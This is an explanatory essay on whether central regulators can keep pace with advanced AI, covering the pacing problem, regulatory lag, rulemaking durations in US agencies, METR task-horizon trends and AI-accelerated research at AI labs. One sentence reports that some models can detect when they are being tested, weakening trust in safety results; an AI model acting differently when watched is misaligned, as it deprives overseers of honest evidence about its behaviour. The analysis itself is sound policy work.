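# Centralised and decentralised governance of advanced AI: can regulators keep up?

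## What is centralised AI governance, and what would it mean for regulators to keep up?

AI governance covers the laws, agencies, technical standards and company practices that control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It is centralised when one authority makes most of the decisions, and decentralised when many bodies or developers share them. Many people doubt that a central authority can write rules as fast as companies improve their models. Some of them conclude that AI will be safer if its development is open and dispersed than if one authority oversees it.

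That conclusion treats two distinctions as one. The first is whether a single regulator makes the rules for a whole territory or many legislatures, agencies, courts and standards bodies make them with none in charge, an arrangement that scholars call polycentric. The second is about who builds and holds the models. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. All four combinations of these arrangements exist.

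| | The developer keeps the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **One regulator** | The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | The Commission enforces the same act against Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models |
| **Many rule-makers** | In the United States, state legislatures, federal agencies and courts each apply rules of their own to OpenAI | The same American bodies each apply their rules to Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models |

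The European row is slightly oversimplified, since national data-protection authorities can also act against both companies, but the table helps show which question an argument applies to. If a regulator is slow, that is a reason to speed it up, replace it or add others alongside it. Whether anyone should be able to download a powerful model is a separate question, which depends on what people would do with the model and whether any rule-maker, fast or slow, could still enforce its rules against them.

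Thousands of people may hold copies of an open-weight model that one well-funded company trained. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and experts that the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, reports that private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. American institutions accounted for 59 of these models, Chinese ones for 35 and the rest of the world for 13. Only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. The panel also describes a fuller kind of openness, in which outsiders take part in the whole development process, but says it is rare. "Decentralised AI" today therefore mostly means that many people use models that few organisations can build.

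Rule-makers can use hard law or soft law. In hard law, a legislature passes a statute and an agency fills in the detail through rulemaking, which means writing binding rules under that statute. Soft law consists of codes, standards and pledges that set expectations but that no court or agency directly enforces. Adam Thierer argued in an essay for The Bridge (2018) that soft law had already become the dominant way of governing emerging technologies in the United States. Soft law can be produced quickly, but showing that it works is harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including both hard and soft law, but little measurement of their real-world effects.

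### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and the regulators that govern it. In an often-quoted line from his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays from the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. The Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach, also associated with the term, holds that there has always been a pacing problem, but he worries that change has now sped up so much that the traditional legal tools may cease to matter.

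The fullest early statement of the case is Marchant's (2011) chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. He traces the complaint back at least to 1986, when the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. He argues that many statutes are written as if circumstances will not change, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that might update them are slowing down. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

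Marchant's evidence is stronger on technology than on law. He cites the rise in internet hosts from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008, and a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing DNA in about a decade. His evidence on law consists mainly of examples that he calls anecdotal and a long list of experts who share his worry. The technology figures also cannot be compared directly with the pace of legal change, because a millionfold rise in internet hosts does not mean that a million times as many rules need changing, and some rules need no change.

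He also grants that slow law has benefits. It gives people stability and avoids rules that lock in an inferior technology before anyone knows which version is best. The law got ahead of the science in the early American litigation over silicone breast implants, when judges and juries had to decide whether the implants were safe before researchers had adequate data. Thierer goes further in The Bridge and thinks innovation advocates are broadly right to see a "pacing benefit", though he too wants some oversight of technologies that could do significant harm.

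### From the Collingridge dilemma to the "evidence dilemma"

Regulators face a difficulty besides speed, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, and both will resist control. A regulator that could write a binding rule overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what rule to write in the technology's early years.

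Collingridge did not think the position hopeless, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices they can correct later, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations where many small ones would do. His preference for small units appeals to advocates of decentralised AI, but it concerns who builds and runs a technology, not how many bodies should regulate it.

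Experience since 1980 is also evidence against the bleakest reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often arrive late and then catch up. Industrial countries, for example, started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Advocates of regulation tend to lose early on, but the harm becomes easier to prove as it grows, and the remedies become harder to dismiss as impossible as engineers improve them.

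In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI restated the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can make consequential decisions now with limited scientific evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to intervene. The phrase had already appeared in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a separate scientific assessment that began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that early action can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

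This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. He stressed the cost of changing a technology once an economy had grown around it. The newer version adds the fear that grave harm will occur before there is proof. It also includes the pacing problem. When the panel published its findings, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt (United Nations, 2026). The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

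### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time between when a new capability or harm appears and when a rule on it applies. It has three parts: recognition lag, before the responsible people notice the problem; decision lag, while they settle on a rule; and application lag, before the rule binds anyone.

Suppose a supermarket opens in January and its customers begin to speed past a nearby school. The council learns of it in April, when parents complain. It votes for a lower speed limit in September, and the limit takes effect the following February, once the signs are up. The lag is thirteen months, with three months for recognition, five for decision and five for application. A roadside speed counter would have shortened only the recognition stage. Letting the council's engineer set limits without a vote would have shortened the decision stage.

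Real cases can be just as uneven. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the law, which it did in 1996. According to Marchant, experts had known for decades that the clause was obsolete, so nearly all of the delay was in deciding to change it.

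Recognising problems is itself a serious difficulty with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Governments lack information partly because the technology is new and partly because companies hold the information. They could reduce the second problem by demanding access.

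### Three standards of keeping up

People who say that regulators cannot keep up may have any of three standards in mind.

The most demanding standard is speed, which requires the regulator to change its rules as fast as the technology changes. Hardly any public body could meet it for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held through a two-year rulemaking, leading systems at the end could complete tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as those at the start could.

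A second standard is fit, meaning that a rule still makes sense on the day it applies. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act failed this standard. Marchant treats them as a textbook case, and Andrew Askland picks them out in his introduction to the 2011 collection. Congress set increasingly strict duties for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied those duties to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and how it was measured. The duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The problem came from a change that Congress itself had provided for, rather than from a new technology.

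The remaining standard is timeliness: the regulator acts before serious harm occurs, however long it took to get there.

A slow regulator can still write rules that fit, because a good rule need not mention the technology that changes. A limit on the pollutants leaving a car's exhaust pipe applies equally to engines that nobody has designed yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A slow regulator can also act in time under pre-market approval, the usual system for new medicines, because a company may not sell a product until the regulator has cleared it. Delay may deprive patients of a treatment they need, which can do grave harm, but it does not put an untested drug on sale. Conversely, an agency that rushes out a rule for every new product may match the industry's pace but produce rules that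 fit badly and prevent little harm.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description fairly well. Inspectors can measure the substance named in an exhaust limit, but a limit on dangerous capabilities depends on tests that are still immature.

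Catching up late also worked for cars only because later controls could contain the damage. A late rule may do little good when harm is sudden or irreversible, and in those cases it matters who holds the model. If a regulator finds a danger in a closed model a year after its release, the developer can still change or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies other people already have.

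## Why might a central regulator fall behind AI developers?

People who expect the pacing problem to defeat a central AI regulator usually have particular reasons in mind, and their argument comes down to six premises:

1. Developers know far more than the regulator about what their models can do.
2. Knowledge of how people use the models, and with what results, lies scattered among millions of users.
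3. A regulator has to follow procedures that take months or years.
4. It has too few staff and too little money.
5. The definitions in its rules go out of date.
6. AI now speeds up AI research, so developers pull further ahead.

They conclude from these premises that a single authority will always be writing rules for models that developers have already replaced. The premises are largely independent, so the argument can still hold without one or two of them. But only the premise about scattered knowledge counts against central authority in particular. The others apply to public regulation at any level, since a state legislature also relies on developers for information, follows procedures and needs money.

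### What developers know and what nobody knows

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR had unusually close access, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

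Developers hold the key information and have a commercial reason to keep it secret. METR had access by agreement, whereas tax inspectors and drug regulators have a legal right to read confidential files, which they keep confidential. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same power. Interpreting the information would be harder than getting access to it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

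The premise about scattered knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued against central economic planning. Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. A shipper, for example, may know that a steamer is about to sail half empty. No planner could collect all such facts before they changed, but prices let people act on them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

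In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the vast, local and changing information that fine-grained AI rules would need, so they end up guessing where the technology is going. For example, a nurse may know that the ward's AI note-taker makes mistakes with one doctor's accent, but regulators in Washington and Brussels don't know this, and neither does the company that trained the model.

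Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a similar gap in official statistics on robots. They show 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024, but not which tasks the robots took over. When a warehouse brings in robots to carry goods, its workers may keep their jobs and go on picking and packing, so employment figures stay the same even though the work has changed. Liu thinks governments could see much of this if they required companies to report deployments in a standard form, which suggests that governments lack some scattered knowledge only because they haven't collected it.

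Hayek's argument is also narrower than its use against AI regulation implies. He opposed planners who direct production in detail, and he favoured general rules that apply to everyone. His reasoning is a strong objection to an agency that decides which hospital wards may use which AI note-taker, but a weak one to an agency that tests whether a few frontier models can help with biological weapons, because a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Prices also leave out harm to outsiders, so the price of a subscription to an AI model does not include the cost of a cyberattack on somebody else.

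### Procedure, money and definitions

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the significant ones and then defend the result in court. Critics say that added procedures have made this process slow and costly, a problem they call ossification. Dickinson takes the point from a 1992 article by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who described rulemaking as weighed down by extra procedures, required analyses and outside review. Agencies respond by issuing guidance documents or enforcing informally instead of making rules, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

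The policy commentator Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the Supreme Court recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new technology is now more likely to lose in court, so it more often has to wait for Congress to pass a new law.

Procedure takes time, but it also has benefits. Public comment is one of the few ways in which the scattered knowledge that Hayek described reaches officials, so an agency that skipped it would act faster but be less well informed.

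A central regulator might fall behind because it has too little money. Kornbluh, who wants much stricter AI rules, puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The AI centre would not need that much to do its job well, since it runs voluntary tests on a small number of models, while the FDA decides whether medicines may go on sale and inspects the factories that make them. But $10 million is still very little for examining products from some of the richest companies in the world.

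However, a small budget is a political decision that Congress could reverse in a single year. Limited funding is also not a reason to prefer dispersed regulation. If good AI testers are scarce and expensive, fifty states that each try to hire their own will find it harder than one national agency would.

Legal definitions can become outdated, but vague wording can cause far more trouble. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still exempts automated typewriters and hand-held calculators from its definition of a computer, which has done little harm. The same act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and judges disagreed for years over whether that made it a crime for employees to misuse an office database, until the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase narrowly in 2021.

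European legislators try to keep definitions from becoming outdated by regulating uses and effects without naming particular technologies, an approach called technology neutrality. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing rapid technological change* that the European Commission's drafting guidance recommends less prescriptive rules for this reason. General wording lasts longer, but as the hacking law shows, people may not know what it covers until a court decides.

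Laws about who is responsible can also become outdated as AI develops. Liu observes that many institutions deal with one firm, product or sector at a time. But if a warehouse robot injures someone, the robot's manufacturer, the supplier of its AI model and the warehouse operator may each have controlled part of what went wrong. Legislators have to decide how to divide duties among them before rewording the law can help.

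### Does AI now speed up AI research?

If AI speeds up its own development, a regulator that kept its present pace would fall further behind each year. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

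Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a research project, and that AI cuts this to nothing. People still have to choose the question, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. The project therefore takes 70% of its former time, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this.

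By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research and that humans remain involved even where AI has taken over some components. AI already wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab attributed the model's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organisational investment.

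Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since the situation may have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely to include the code-writing that the October report also acknowledged. The company also had reason to reassure readers in a safety report and to impress them in an interview about new products.

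The October finding is based on the lab's measurements, so it is stronger evidence about that period than the interview. A real speed-up of about two times seems likely at Anthropic. The premise therefore holds for at least one leading developer, though it is uncertain how strongly, and a regulator without access to either company's records would have little chance of finding out.

### What doubles every four months

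Many versions of the argument rely on a single number. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire writes that two studies independently found that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, McGuire adds, the best models at the time of the 2028 presidential election will be 250 times more capable than those of 2026, or roughly eight doublings.

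Capability has no natural unit, so researchers use the length of tasks as a stand-in. One of McGuire's two links is to an AI Digest page on time horizons, a measure that METR devised. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has each AI model attempt them. A model tends to succeed on the shorter tasks and fail on the longer ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that length is four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method.

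*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two estimates, from METR's data, of how quickly the longest time horizon doubles. The estimate is 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days).

The trend is impressive, but it is a limited measure of AI capabilities. A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the horizon at 80% reliability is roughly four times shorter. The data are also weakest for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

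METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Progress remains fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

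McGuire also links to research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covers a much wider range of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, drawn from nearly every sort of American occupation. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of the results, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The paper's July 2026 version finds that the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, even faster than McGuire's figure.

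Progress looks much slower when the same data are measured by success rate instead of task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. At one doubling every 2.7 months, task length would have grown 47-fold over those fifteen months.

Both descriptions are correct. In this study, making a task ten times as long lowers a model's success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If the success rate rises by ten points at every task length, the model matches its old rate on tasks more than forty times as long. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time with virtually no extra automation. They prefer to track the failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

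### A worked example

Studies of rulemaking in other fields give two estimates of how long it takes, 401 days and seven years. At one doubling every four months, 401 days allows about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, and seven years allows 21, or an increase of about two million times. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate used.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth over 401 days | Growth over seven years |
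|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's 2019–2025 trend, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 4 times | 8,500 times |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 8 times | 750,000 times |
| 4 months | McGuire | 10 times | 2.1 million times |
| 2.7 months | Mertens and colleagues | 29 times | 2.3 billion times |

By every estimate, models will improve a good deal before the shorter rulemaking is finished. Over seven years, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 200,000 and mean little. Starting from GPT-4's four minutes, 21 doublings would give a model a 50% chance of completing a task that takes one person 70 years of full-time work, and nobody has timed people on such tasks.

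Even a reliable ratio would not measure how outdated a rule is. For example, an agency might spend 401 days on a rule for chatbot companies. The rule would require them to report serious incidents within three days, keep records for five years, name a responsible manager, tell users they are talking to a machine, and test the chatbot's written answers for instructions on making weapons. During those 401 days, task length might grow tenfold, and chatbots might also become able to produce video and operate other software.

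Four of the five requirements still make sense on the day the rule takes effect. The testing requirement needs rewriting because it covers only written answers. One-fifth of the rule is therefore out of date, which nobody could have worked out from the tenfold increase in task length. The arrival of video would have left a gap in the tests even if task length had not grown, and companies could still report incidents within three days if it had grown a thousandfold.

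The ratio does show that the agency's evidence about danger came from models much weaker than those its rule will govern, so the agency should recheck any threshold or test based on that evidence before the rule takes effect.

### Is lag the right complaint?

Some scholars reject the idea that law lags behind technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard, has long criticised this "law lag" story for assuming that technology advances by itself and law only responds. Law is involved from the start, because patents, contracts, company law and public funding help to bring a technology into being. If everyone accepts that law is bound to be late, officials who choose not to act can blame the speed of the technology.

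American experience with AI gives this objection some force. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, by a count that Dickinson cites, but Congress passed no general AI law. Its members knew about AI but failed to agree on what to do, which is a different problem from AI changing faster than they could respond. But even after a legislature decides to regulate, the government still has to gather evidence, write rules and hire people, and models keep changing while it does.

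Dickinson, objecting from the opposite political direction, thinks the law should not try to keep up. He finds that technologies from the printing press to the elevator and ChatGPT have prompted wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that hasty statutes lock in early designs, and that large companies shape these statutes to keep out smaller rivals. The general law of injury, contract and crime already applies to AI, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Judges can adapt these principles case by case, and new laws should be "rare, modest, and general".

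The case for relying on general law is persuasive for familiar harms with an identifiable victim and culprit, such as defamation or a faulty product. It is weaker where harm is catastrophic or hard to trace. Courts mostly act after an injury has occurred, and no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start. A victim may also be unable to show which model was involved. Courts can also be hasty, as the breast-implant litigation showed.

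Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. On this view, a regulator has to keep up with the spread of AI through hospitals, banks and schools, which is slower than the release of new models. Mertens and colleagues offer some support, finding that AI improves gradually across many kinds of work and concluding that governments still have several years to prepare for labour market disruption.

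The argument from slow adoption works less well for deliberate misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its routines before AI alters much, but a criminal who wants to find a flaw in a bank's software needs only access to a capable model. McGuire writes that AI tools are already better than the best human professionals at finding critical vulnerabilities in secure software. Regulators may therefore have to address such dangers by the day a model is released. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions despite slow adoption, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

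A small survey of European specialists identifies a different main difficulty. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to take part in a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that brings out experts' disagreements as well as their common ground. Twenty-nine responded in mid-2024: 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and industry supplied only two responses in one round and one in the other. The respondents gave informed opinions before the events of 2025 and 2026, and the survey did not measure how fast any regulator works.

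The panel broadly agreed that whether European AI law stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. If so, careful definitions and quick drafting will achieve little without people to carry out inspections.

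## How long have regulators taken in other fields?

The figures of 401 days and seven years both come from studies of American federal agencies. The researchers timed different rules, measured from different starting points and used different kinds of average. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting only one can make regulators look either fairly quick or very slow.

Most of the evidence is American because federal agencies publish their proposed and final rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Researchers can count the days between the two, but it is much harder to tell when an agency started work on a rule.

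### Did added procedure slow agencies down?

Thomas McGarity and others who make the ossification argument hold that agencies wrote rules fairly easily until the mid-1970s, when the courts, the White House and Congress all began to demand more of them. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this at the Department of the Interior, which looks after federal land, national parks and endangered species. They found 2,792 proposals that the department had put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990, matched them to 2,718 final rules, and compared the years up to 1975 with later years.

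Procedure does not seem to have stifled the department's rulemaking. The department made an average of 72 proposals a year in 1955–1975 and 111 a year in 1976–1990, and its final rules rose from 62 a year to 94, both increases of just over 50%. It finalised nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later one.

Yackee and Yackee found the strongest sign of change in the speed of rulemaking. Before 1976, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90% within a year. From 1976, it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and it needed roughly two years to reach 90%. These percentages exclude proposals the department dropped.

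Some of the slowdown came from new work under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which required the department's wildlife service to decide which species to protect. Those decisions involve difficult science and political fights. The service finished a little under 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with virtually all of its other rules.

A longer process may still be acceptable. McGarity noted that the Federal Trade Commission took one to two years to make a rule in the 1960s, and complained that an average rule might now take five. Only 17 of the Interior Department's rules, less than 1%, took five years or more. The public also got more information in return for the wait. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 words to 4,014. In one final rule from 1959, the department said it had considered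 "all relevant matters presented", but not what they were or whether it had received any.

In a rebuttal in the same issue of the law review, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) objects mainly to counting only the time after a rule is proposed. Courts reject a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, so an agency has to do most of the work before it publishes anything. Pierce cites a study of 90 air-pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which spent an average of four years on each before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. If that ratio held elsewhere, a rule that took two years from proposal would have taken more than seven in total. But the 90 rules set limits on toxic emissions from industry, and there is little reason to think that a change to a national park's rules needs as much preparation.

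Pierce also thinks that Yackee and Yackee tested the wrong rules. He says ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules issued each year, and that agencies can still issue the rest quickly. He concedes that supporters of the theory, including himself, have often described it more broadly. He also rejects 1976 as a dividing line, because the courts had already made rulemaking burdensome by then and the Supreme Court removed part of the burden in 1973 and 1978. That history may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with a department that, before 1976, was finishing 90% of its rules within a year.

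Pierce goes back to 1852 for an example of an unburdened regulator, a board that Congress set up to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and within five years it had cut explosions by 80%. The modern road-safety agency, by contrast, needed almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These are only two cases, and Pierce admits that nobody has yet systematically studied how long high-stakes rules take from start to finish.

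An earlier study, Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), had partly answered the complaint about the sample by using data from every active rule-writing agency between 1983 and 2006. *In Search of Slowness*, legal scholar Cary Coglianese's appraisal in The Regulatory Review, puts the sample at 14,495 rules and reports that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that had to pass a White House review generally moved faster than the others, perhaps because agencies gave them more attention. The White House review seemed to add delay only to the few rules that had already taken a long time for other reasons. Yackee and Yackee also report that rules agencies had labelled significant were no more likely than others to be delayed.

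That last result counts against Pierce's narrower version of the theory, though the 2010 study also measured time from the proposal. McGarity raised a more basic objection in conversation with Yackee and Yackee, saying that rulemaking should be compared with how well it ought to work, not with how it used to work. They replied that such a claim may be impossible to test.

Agencies probably take longer than they once did to turn a proposal into a rule, at least at the Interior Department. The evidence that procedure has severely hampered them is weak. Nobody knows how much extra time they now spend before proposing a rule.

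### Thirteen months or seven years

A study published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, in its magazine *Regulation* found that agencies took a median of 401 days, or about 13 months, to finish a major rule. It covered 361 rules from 2005 to 2014, each with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million. It measured the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, where agencies list the rules they are working on, to the final rule's publication in the Federal Register. Agencies finished 46.3% of the rules in under a year, but 34 rules took more than five years and another six took more than ten.

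The seven-year figure comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 to protect American workers from hazards such as toxic dust and unguarded machinery. The standards took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to issue. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

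Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, produced a figure in between. Its president, Weissman (2016), told a congressional committee that agencies had taken an average of 2.4 years per rule to complete 736 economically significant rules that they began and finished between 1996 and 2016. The government calls rules economically significant when they are above roughly the same $100 million threshold.

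| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Published proposal | From 1976, 65% finished within a year and about 90% within two |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules from all agencies, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median of 401 days |
| Weissman | 736 economically significant rules from all agencies, 1996–2016 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Mean of 2.4 years |
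| GAO | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Mean of 93 months |

The Cato Institute and Public Citizen used the same government list, the same starting point and similar rules, so the type of average each reported probably explains much of the gap between their figures. The Cato Institute, which thinks agencies regulate too readily, reported the median, while Public Citizen, which thinks they protect people too slowly, reported the mean. If an agency finished five rules in 6, 9, 13, 20 and 120 months, the median, or middle value, would be 13 months, but the ten-year rule would pull the mean up to nearly 34 months. The median is the better guide to an ordinary rule, but it doesn't show the long delays that worry Public Citizen.

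GAO's data show most clearly how much the starting point matters, because GAO timed the same standards from two points. OSHA took 93 months to issue them counting from the first public sign of work, but only 39 months counting from the published proposal, so more than half of the time passed before the public saw a draft.

Even GAO's longer measure can start late. In 2000 the EPA proposed to regulate the mercury that power stations release. It issued rules in 2005, but a court struck them down in 2008. The agency proposed new rules in 2011 and made them final the same year. The process took less than a year if counted from the 2011 proposal, but eleven years if counted from 2000. Litigation continued after that, but Weissman quotes a 2016 news report that most utilities had already complied.

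Differences between agencies are larger still. In Weissman's figures, an economically significant rule took an average of 0.9 years at the Department of Education, 1.5 at the Interior Department, 3.8 at the EPA and 5.4 at the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA. The average for OSHA alone was 12.5 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), and OSHA's rule on silica dust, which scars workers' lungs, took more than 19. The Cato Institute also found that OSHA averaged a decade, but it had data on only four OSHA rules. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 262 of the 736 rules in Public Citizen's data and took an average of 1.7 years, so its speed strongly affects a government-wide average.

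These figures also support part of Pierce's complaint. The Interior Department, where Yackee and Yackee looked for ossification, is one of the faster departments, so their results are probably weak evidence about OSHA.

Some final rules have no proposal, which shortens the average time. An agency may skip the proposal if it has "good cause", for instance in an emergency. The Cato Institute's sample includes 22 final rules that agencies published without a proposal and before listing them in the Unified Agenda. Excluding them raises the median from 401 days to 440. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 1,177 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them without a proposal, including 55 in response to Covid-19. They asked for comments afterwards on nearly all of those they issued as interim rules.

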